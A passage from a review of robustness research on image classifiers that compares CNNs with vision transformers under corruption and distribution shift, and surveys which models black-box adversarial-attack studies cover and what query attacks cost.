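| Wang and colleagues | DeiT-S and redesigned ResNets | ImageNet | DeiT's recipe for all, 300 epochs |
| Tang and colleagues | 49 architectures | ImageNet | Light augmentation for all, 100 epochs |
| Pinto and colleagues | ConvNeXt, BiT, ViT and Swin | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | Each model's published recipe |

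Their corruption errors also may not be directly comparable. Bai and colleagues report 57.9 for a ResNet-50 that is about as accurate on clean images as the one with an mCE of 76.7. Their figure is probably the plain average error, not divided by AlexNet's. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both kinds of average and warns that the procedure for ImageNet-C differs slightly between papers. The figures of Wang and Tang and their colleagues appear to be on the same scale as Bai's. The EfficientNet scores from the AdvProp experiments are relative to AlexNet, so the 59.4 for EfficientNet-B7 does not show that it is less robust than a DeiT-S at 48.0.

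### What survived changes to the recipe

In their matched comparison, Bai and colleagues tried three ways of removing the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. They gave ResNet-50 DeiT's full training recipe, searched for a better recipe one setting at a time, and distilled each model into the other.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | Corruption error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
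|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S, taught by ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 10.9% | 49.3 | 11.9% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

The best recipe used the SGD optimiser, a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve, and augmentation with RandAugment and MixUp. DeiT-S was still clearly ahead of ResNet-50, and Bai and colleagues concluded that training was not the key to the difference, but the recipe cut the gap in corruption error from 9.9 to 4.3 points, so training explains more than half of that gap. The recipe also closed about half the gap on Stylized-ImageNet and a third of the gap on ImageNet-A, whose images were selected in a way that disadvantages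 ResNet-50.

A ResNet-50 distilled from DeiT did not acquire its robustness, and a DeiT-S distilled from ResNet-50 did much better on shifted images than its teacher. The team took this as evidence that the robustness comes from the architecture. The result fits that view, but distillation trains a student to copy its teacher only on the training images, and two networks that agree on those images can still respond differently to foggy ones.

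Longer training also narrowed the robustness gap between models of similar clean accuracy. After 300 epochs, clean accuracy was 79.9% for DeiT-S and 80.2% for ResNet-101. DeiT-S scored 19.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with 17.6% for ResNet-101, and had a corruption error of 42.8, compared with 45.8. ResNet-101 needed twice as many parameters as DeiT-S to get that close.

To test the role of attention more directly, the team fed features from a ResNet-18 into a small DeiT. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than DeiT-S. This supports the use of transformer blocks but can't isolate the effect of self-attention, because a transformer block also has its own normalisation, activation function and fully connected layers.

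### Three changes to a CNN

Wang and colleagues tested those other parts of the design. They built four ResNet variants with depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, and kept the computation close to that of DeiT-S. They then made three changes:

- **A patch stem.** The first layer cuts the image into separate 16×16 patches, as ViT does. This gave the largest gains on Stylized-ImageNet, of 4.1 to 6.6 points, and lowered corruption error by 4.0 to 5.8 points. It cost 1.2 to 2.1 points of clean accuracy. Patches of 4×4 pixels brought no consistent benefit.
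- **Larger filters.** Widening the depth-wise filters from 3×3 to as much as 13×13 let each layer use a larger area. Clean accuracy and robustness generally improved, but the gains levelled off at the largest sizes.
- **Fewer activation and normalisation layers.** Each block kept one of each instead of three. The position mattered a great deal, and keeping the wrong activation layer could lower clean accuracy by more than ten points.

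The next table follows the variant whose block is arranged like ConvNeXt's. The larger filters are 11×11.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corruption error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN before the changes | 79.7% | 47.9 | 12.9% |
| Patch stem only | 77.9% | 43.9 | 17.0% |
| Fewer layers only | 80.5% | 45.0 | 14.3% |
| Larger filters and fewer layers | 81.4% | 42.9 | 15.8% |
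| All three changes | 79.2% | 40.9 | 20.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8 | 16.2% |

With larger filters and fewer layers, the CNN almost matched DeiT-S under corruption even without the patch stem. With all three changes, it beat DeiT-S on both tests and on drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. Repeated training runs varied by no more than 0.6 points, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

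The four redesigned CNNs still scored below DeiT-S on ImageNet-A. At the usual 224 pixels, they scored 11.8% to 14.0%, and DeiT-S scored 19.9%. At 320 pixels, they scored 19.0% to 22.3%, and DeiT-S scored 23.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than usual, which would make resolution more important.

The experiment shows that a CNN can match DeiT-S on most of these tests without attention. The same study also provides evidence that attention isn't enough to make a model robust. Swin-T, which uses attention, had a corruption error of 48.4, while ConvNeXt-T, which doesn't, had 41.6. Both had higher clean accuracy than DeiT-S. But Swin's attention covers only small windows, so this result doesn't show whether attention across the whole image helps.

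Wang and colleagues also repeated the distillation from DeiT-S. The redesigned CNNs again outperformed their teacher on the shifted images, but they had already done so without distillation. For the variant in the table, corruption error was almost the same with distillation (41.1) as without it (40.9).

A convolutional stem, like the one that helped Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained ViT-S, raised clean accuracy compared with 16×16 patches but was less useful against corruption. The better first layer may therefore depend on whether the model needs to withstand adversarial attacks or image corruption.

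### Light augmentation for every model

Tang and colleagues found that CNNs were more robust to natural shifts than ViTs when all models were trained in nearly the same way. On ImageNet-C, the five best models were all CNNs, led by ResNeXt-101. ResNet-50 scored 41.4 and ViT-B/16 scored 30.0.

The shared training recipe suited the CNNs much better. It included random crops, flips and colour changes, but none of the strong augmentation that ViTs usually need when trained on ImageNet alone. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% clean accuracy, about ten points below ResNet-50, so it was a poor classifier even before any corruption.

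Small changes in training removed the deficit. Dropout alone raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-C score to 40.5, and DeiT's recipe raised it to 41.5, level with ResNet-50 under the light recipe. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised the ViT to 50.2 but ResNet-50 only to 42.7. The original ranking fairly reflects how these architectures perform with the light recipe, but it is weak evidence of how a well-trained ViT performs.

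Swin again behaved differently from the plain ViTs. Swin-B ranked first and Swin-S third on ImageNet-A, even with light augmentation. Tang and colleagues suspect that Swin benefits from its CNN-like local windows and hierarchical layout.

A less familiar distribution shift occurs when software decodes and resizes the same image file slightly differently in training and in use. Of the 49 architectures tested, EfficientNet-B4 had the most stable accuracy across these differences.

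### Larger models with more training data

Pinto and colleagues argued that training CNNs and transformers with the same recipe can make either family perform worse. They therefore compared published models, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, assuming that a user wants the best available model. The table includes ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings.

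| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | 84.7% | 49.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0% | 24.2% | 43.2% | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3% | 58.2% | 64.6% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | 85.8% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 48.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4% | 47.1% | 61.5% | 46.0% |

ConvNeXt and Swin had nearly the same accuracy at both sizes. Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are both transformers with almost the same number of parameters, but their accuracy on ImageNet-A differed by about 25 points. Accuracy thus varied much more among transformers than between the best transformer and the best CNN.

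Pre-training also had a larger effect than the choice between ConvNeXt and Swin. Without ImageNet-21k pre-training, ConvNeXt-B scored 35.8% on ImageNet-A and Swin-B scored 34.4%, each about 16 points lower than with it.

Even how the test images were prepared could reverse a ranking. For the main results, Pinto and colleagues used the standard procedure of shrinking each image and cropping it to the central 224×224 pixels. When they switched to the settings recommended for each model, the smallest BiT model rose from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A and overtook ViT-B/16, which scored 23.3%. The largest BiT rose from 30.8% to 58.5%, close to Swin-L. The weights were the same in both tests, so part of the ResNets' apparent weakness on ImageNet-A came from resizing and cropping.

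They raised a similar objection to earlier claims, including Paul and Chen's, that transformers are far better at noticing unfamiliar objects. The usual test mixes 10,000 ordinary images with 2,000 from classes the model never learned, and this imbalance affects one common score, the area under the precision–recall curve. The small BiT scored 23.3 and ViT-L/16 scored 64.6, while random guessing would get about 17. With equal numbers of both kinds of image, the models scored 60.1 and 88.9, and random guessing would get 50. ViT-L/16 was still much better than the small BiT, which has less than a tenth of its parameters. On the area under the ROC curve, which the imbalance does not affect, ConvNeXt-XL scored 90.0, nearly matching ViT-L/16's 90.6.

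### Shortcuts that both families take

Pinto and colleagues found that transformers did not generally depend less on textures and backgrounds than convolutional networks, as would be expected if self-attention led models to use the whole object. On pictures whose shape and texture conflict, accuracy was 30.8% for ViT-B/16, 30.6% for the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and 27.0% for Swin-B. ViT-L/16 did much better than the rest, at 47.2%, but Swin-L reached only 30.1%.

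Moving objects from backgrounds of their own class to backgrounds of random classes tests how much a model relies on the background. The change lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for ConvNeXt-B, 4.3 for ViT-B/16 and 4.5 for Swin-B. The smallest BiT, a ResNet, lost 7.0 points, so comparing transformers only with small ResNets would have overstated the benefit of attention.

In a third test, each training picture joined a handwritten digit, the easy clue, to a small photograph, the hard one. Either was enough to identify the class. The team then replaced either the photograph or the digit with a random one. With random photographs, nearly every model stayed close to 100% accuracy. With random digits, accuracy fell to about 50%, chance level for two classes. ViT-L/16 deviated slightly, at 95.7% and 52.8%. The other transformers and all the CNNs had learned to rely on the digit and ignore the photograph.

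## Which models attack studies cover, and why recent ones are covered unevenly

White-box studies of ViT, DeiT and Swin are plentiful, although both white-box and black-box studies of recent classifiers are often described as scarce. Black-box tests of recent models also exist, but they concentrate on a few architectures, rely mostly on transfer attacks, and seldom include strong defences.

### White-box studies since 2021

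In 2021, six papers compared ViT or DeiT with ResNets under white-box attack. Later studies ran white-box attacks on Swin, ConvNeXt, state-space models, DINOv2 and CLIP. Defended transformers also get regular white-box testing, because RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which is mainly white-box. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues described the existing attacks on ViTs as mostly white-box or transfer attacks, and found a lack of attacks that need only labels.

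The statement about white-box studies applies better to undefended EfficientNets. The only systematic results come from Tang and colleagues, who attacked B0 to B4. EfficientNet's weights are public, so researchers could run more tests.

Outsiders can't run white-box attacks on a model that a company offers only through an interface. The company can run them and publish the results, but nobody else can check those results without the weights.

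### Gaps among 164 black-box attacks

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023. They sorted the attacks by what the attacker knows and can do, using four questions:

- Can the attacker query the target before the final attempt?
- If so, does each answer contain only a label, the confidences for the top few classes, or the confidences for all classes?
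- Does the attacker's own data match the target's training data completely, partly or not at all?
- Does the attacker have enough data to train a useful model?

The answers give 24 combinations, and the survey found no attack for 12 of them. In eight of those 12, the attacker has plenty of data, but it matches the target's training data only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice, because an attacker can easily download many photographs but can rarely obtain a company's private training set. But most transfer studies on ImageNet train the surrogate and the target on the same images.

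Only one of the 164 attacks was designed for models that return confidence scores for just their top few classes, although many commercial services work this way. The survey gives the example of Clarifai, whose models return scores for at most 200 classes. To test whether existing methods would carry over, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a model that returns only its top label and that label's confidence. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries per image, the adapted attack clearly beat the earlier one designed for this setting, but it mostly did worse than SignFlip, which ignores the confidence and uses only the label. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so there is probably room for much better attacks on such services.

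These gaps concern the attacker's access and data. The survey does not count how many of the 164 attacks were tested on transformers, so it can't show whether researchers neglect recent architectures.

### Ten theories of transfer, tested without transformers

Djilani and colleagues examined the experiments behind ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer. Some concern the models, for example that networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries or gradients. Others concern the perturbation, for example that it transfers better if its parts interact less.

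| Theory | Largest dataset | Adversarial training of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | ImageNet | With FGSM |
| Decision boundary similarity | ImageNet | None |
| Gradient similarity | MNIST | None |
| Adversarial subspaces | MNIST | With FGSM |
| Non-robust features | ImageNet | With PGD |
| Model complexity | ImageNet | None |
| Perturbation interactions | ImageNet | With FGSM |
| Spectral properties | CIFAR-10 | With PGD |
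| Knowledge transferability | STL-10 | None |
| Generalisation gap | CIFAR-100 | None |

All ten theories were tested only on CNNs or simple feed-forward networks, not on transformers. This is partly because of their age. The linearity theory, for example, dates from 2014, six years before ViT. Djilani and colleagues accept that many of the experiments followed the best practice of their time. Half of the theories were tested only on undefended models. Tests of the other half included adversarially trained models, but not the stronger defences that now lead RobustBench.

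Djilani and colleagues found a gap in defence research too. None of the designers of the 20 highest-ranked ImageNet defences on RobustBench had examined whether the defended model might help an attacker as a surrogate. In Djilani and colleagues' tests it did, at least against other defended models.

### The models in BlackboxBench

BlackboxBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, covers 59 attacks, but its choice of ImageNet models is much less balanced.

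| Attack type | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Query | ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-V3, ConvNeXt, ViT-B/16 | Three ResNet-50s |
| Transfer | ResNet-50, ResNet-152, VGG-19, Inception-V3, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-V2, SENet-154, ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, PNASNet, MNASNet, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B/16, Swin-B | ResNet-50, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B |

The benchmark's five undefended targets for query attacks include one transformer, and its 14 for transfer attacks include two. AlexNet, EfficientNet and DeiT are absent. All three defended targets for query attacks are ResNet-50s, so the benchmark doesn't test how well a defended transformer resists these attacks.

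The benchmark contains 14,950 evaluations, each testing one attack on one target under one setting. Transfer attacks account for 13,332 of them (89%) and label-only attacks for 630 (4%). These totals include both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The main score for a transfer attack is its average success rate over all 17 ImageNet targets, of which 14 are CNNs. An attack that fooled every CNN on every image and never fooled a transformer would average 14/17, or 82%, which is more than the best combination of two attacks achieved (78.5%). An attack can therefore have a high average even if it always fails against transformers, so a reader who cares about ViT or Swin needs the separate results. The paper's overview graphs show only ResNet-50 for query attacks and only averages for transfer attacks, but Zheng and colleagues publish the fuller tables on a website.

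### A sample of six papers

The models targeted in other recent papers give a rough idea of whether BlackboxBench is typical. The sample below combines BlackboxBench with five of these papers. Four are the studies by Djilani and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, Zimmer and Karame, and Wang and colleagues. The fifth, *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026), presents FRO, a transfer attack that stretches parts of the image and tilts it in perspective before each gradient calculation. This Liu is not the first author of the 55-model comparison.

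The six papers are a convenience sample of those that clearly list their ImageNet targets. Most are directly relevant to comparing CNNs with transformers, so the sample probably overstates how often black-box papers include a transformer. "Yes" in the table means that at least one undefended model from that family was a target.

| Paper | AlexNet | VGG | ResNet | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt | ViT | DeiT | Swin |
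|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Transfer only |
| Djilani and colleagues | – | – | Yes | – | Defended only | Defended only | – | Defended only |
| Zhou and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Zimmer and Karame | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues (FRO) | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
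| Papers out of six | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Five of the six papers tested attacks on at least one transformer. ResNet is the only family in all six. ConvNeXt appears in two papers, DeiT in one, and EfficientNet and AlexNet in none.

Fewer studies cover particular combinations of model and attack. Only Zheng and colleagues attacked an undefended ConvNeXt, and only Djilani and colleagues ran query attacks on defended transformers. An EfficientNet-B0 does appear in the sample as one of ten surrogates in an attack that Djilani and colleagues ran.

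Papers outside the sample fill some of the gaps. Nakka and Alahi tested transfer attacks on 41 targets, including AlexNet and an EfficientNetV2-M. Two label-only studies from 2026, one by Duwe, Münz and Hoos and one by Chistyakova and Pautov, compared a ViT with ResNet-50.

Many of these "recent" models are also several years old. None of the undefended targets in the two transfer papers from 2026 has an architecture newer than 2021. The papers are much more up to date on attacks than on classifiers.

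Which defended models a study tests can change its conclusion even more than which architectures it tests. FRO fooled three adversarially trained Inception-based networks on 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% of images. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, no pure transfer attack with an undefended surrogate succeeded on more than 3% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The perturbation budget was 16/255 for FRO and 4/255 for the ResNet-50, which explains part of the difference, and the attacks also differed. Even so, the two papers give very different impressions of how well adversarial training protects against transfer attacks.

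*TransferBench* (2025) makes the related criticism that earlier evaluations of attacks combining several surrogates with a few queries neglected robust targets and the choice of surrogates. It found that refining these attacks with queries brought little or no benefit across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Comparison with earlier work

Researchers most often say they choose models for comparability. Zimmer and Karame chose ResNets because of "their wide adoption". Zheng and colleagues followed earlier papers in choosing models for transfer attacks, and Zhou and colleagues present their eight targets as a basis for fair comparison. This makes sense for a paper that proposes a new attack, since readers want to know whether it beats older attacks on the same networks, but each such paper also gives later researchers another reason to use ResNet-50.

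Shared software may have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues maintain TransferAttack, a library of transfer attacks, and Liu and colleagues took four of the five attacks they compared with FRO from it without changes. They tested FRO on five transformers, including all four in Wang and colleagues' benchmark (ViT, Swin, PiT and Visformer). Liu and colleagues don't say that the library guided their choice of targets, but if it did, that would explain why PiT and Visformer each appear in two papers of the sample while the better-known DeiT appears in one.

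Researchers reuse attack settings from earlier papers, as well as models. Both 2026 transfer papers allow a change of 16/255 and ten steps for untargeted attacks. To test whether a fixed number of steps gives a fair comparison, Suya and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks on a DenseNet, first for 100 steps each and then for 30 minutes per batch of images. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM with equal steps but better with equal time, because each of its steps took about half as long. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% after the 40 steps usual for targeted attacks to nearly 80% with enough steps. Reusing the same settings makes results easy to compare, but it can preserve a misleading ranking.

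### Attack code written for CNNs

Some attack code works only with certain networks. The skip gradient method (SGM) takes more of its gradient from a network's shortcut connections. The implementation available to Djilani and colleagues supported only ResNets and DenseNets as surrogates, so they left SGM out of two experiments. The GHOST attack also needs shortcut connections. Djilani and colleagues selected defended models partly for their compatibility with every attack.

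This limitation comes more from the software than from transformers. A ViT also has skip connections around its attention layers, and Zheng and colleagues used SGM with a group of surrogates that included ViT-B/16. Attacks that target a CNN's internal features may need more adaptation to work on a ViT, because a ViT stores its features as tokens.

Incompatible code mainly limits which models can be surrogates in transfer attacks. Any classifier can be the target, and a query attack such as Square Attack runs unchanged on a DeiT or an EfficientNet. The attack may still suit the architecture poorly, as Zhou and colleagues argue for label-only attacks on ViTs.

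### What ten million queries cost

Zheng and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 images, so one attack on one model could need ten million queries. The cost depends on where the model runs.

On a researcher's own machine, the time is roughly

time = calls × operations per image / operations per second

Classifying one 224×224 image takes about 4.1 billion multiply-add steps with ResNet-50 and 17.6 billion with ViT-B/16. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately doubles these figures. Suppose that a GPU sustains 50 trillion operations per second, a small fraction of the peak speed of current data-centre chips. The times are then

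ResNet-50: 10⁷ × 8.2 × 10⁹ / (5 × 10¹³) = 1,640 seconds, or 27 minutes

ViT-B/16: 10⁷ × 35.2 × 10⁹ / (5 × 10¹³) = 7,040 seconds, or about 2 hours

The 10,000 queries for an image have to run in sequence, because each depends on the result of the previous one. But the GPU can stay busy by processing many images at once.

Suppose a commercial interface costs $1 per 1,000 images. Prices differ between services, and the total cost scales with the price. The next table applies both assumptions to the limits used in several studies.

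| Test | Calls at most | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack, 1,000 images | 1,000 | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | $1 |
| Zhou and colleagues' tuning runs, 100 images × 4,000 queries | 400,000 | 1 minute | 5 minutes | $400 |
| Zimmer and Karame, 1,000 × 500 | 500,000 | 1 minute | 6 minutes | $500 |
| Zheng and colleagues, untargeted, 1,000 × 10,000 | 10 million | 27 minutes | 2 hours | $10,000 |
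| Zheng and colleagues, targeted, 1,000 × 100,000 | 100 million | 4.6 hours | 20 hours | $100,000 |

These times include only how long the target model takes to answer queries. An attack that trains a surrogate model or computes gradients on one takes additional time, and Suya and colleagues recommend reporting this local running time along with the number of queries.

Computing time can't explain why so few studies run query attacks on EfficientNet, DeiT, Swin or ConvNeXt. Running all 29 query attacks in BlackboxBench, each to its full query limit for untargeted attacks, would take about 13 hours on ResNet-50 and 57 hours on ViT-B/16. Even on a GPU ten times slower, a single attack on ViT-B/16 would finish within a day. EfficientNet-B0 needs even less computation, about 0.4 billion multiply-adds per image. B7 needs about 37 billion because its images are larger, so one attack would take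 roughly four hours.

White-box tests take far less compute than query attacks, which may have helped them accumulate faster. One PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, about three times the work of a forward pass alone, so 20 steps take about as much compute as 60 queries. But this is at most a small part of the explanation, because both kinds of test are practical on open models.

Cost is a serious obstacle to large query studies of closed models. Running all 29 attacks through the interface could cost $290,000 at the assumed price. Rate limits are another obstacle, since ten million calls at ten per second take more than 11 days.

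These are upper limits, because most attacks stop as soon as they succeed. In a test by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack needed an average of 2,317 queries per image, but 117 when it first tried perturbations made on four surrogate models. That would lower the price of attacking 1,000 images from $2,317 to $117. An attacker without surrogates that resemble the target would save less.

Testing a transfer attack on a closed model costs almost nothing because it needs only one call per image, so price would not explain a shortage of such tests.

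### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Suya and colleagues say that real attackers are constrained by query rate limits, cost and the risk of arousing suspicion. The first two would also affect researchers, although Suya and colleagues don't present any of these constraints as reasons for researchers to avoid commercial models. Closed models don't always have such limits. If a company ships its model in encrypted form on the customer's own hardware, the customer can query it as often as they like without seeing the weights.

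A model behind an interface often gives an attacker less useful answers than a local model does. In a targeted test by Suya and colleagues, the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images within 10,000 queries, while attacks that used all the scores succeeded on nearly every image. A closed model that returns only labels could therefore appear much more robust than an open one simply because the attacker sees less.

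Hidden preprocessing can have the same effect. A service may shrink, crop or compress an image before classifying it, which can remove part of the perturbation. Djilani and colleagues cite earlier work in which unknown preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective until the attacker accounted for it.

A provider can also replace the model without announcing it. If this happened during an attack that ran for 11 days, the early and late images would have been tested on different models, and nobody could repeat the experiment. This is a plausible reason to prefer models with downloadable weights, but it is an inference from how such services work.

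Only weak evidence supports another possible explanation, that researchers have moved on to multimodal models, which handle images and text together. Wang and colleagues' review covers attacks on object detectors and large language models, and *AGC* attacked CLIP in 2026. But the review also lists more than a hundred transfer attacks on image classifiers, and FRO added another in July 2026. Researchers are still attacking classifiers, and the standard targets have changed little.

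Closed models would not be useful for comparing architectures even if researchers could query them without limit. If the provider doesn't disclose whether its classifier is a CNN or a transformer, how large it is or how it was trained, researchers can't attribute a 40% attack success rate to attention, convolution or the training recipe, and the result applies only to that service on the day of the test.
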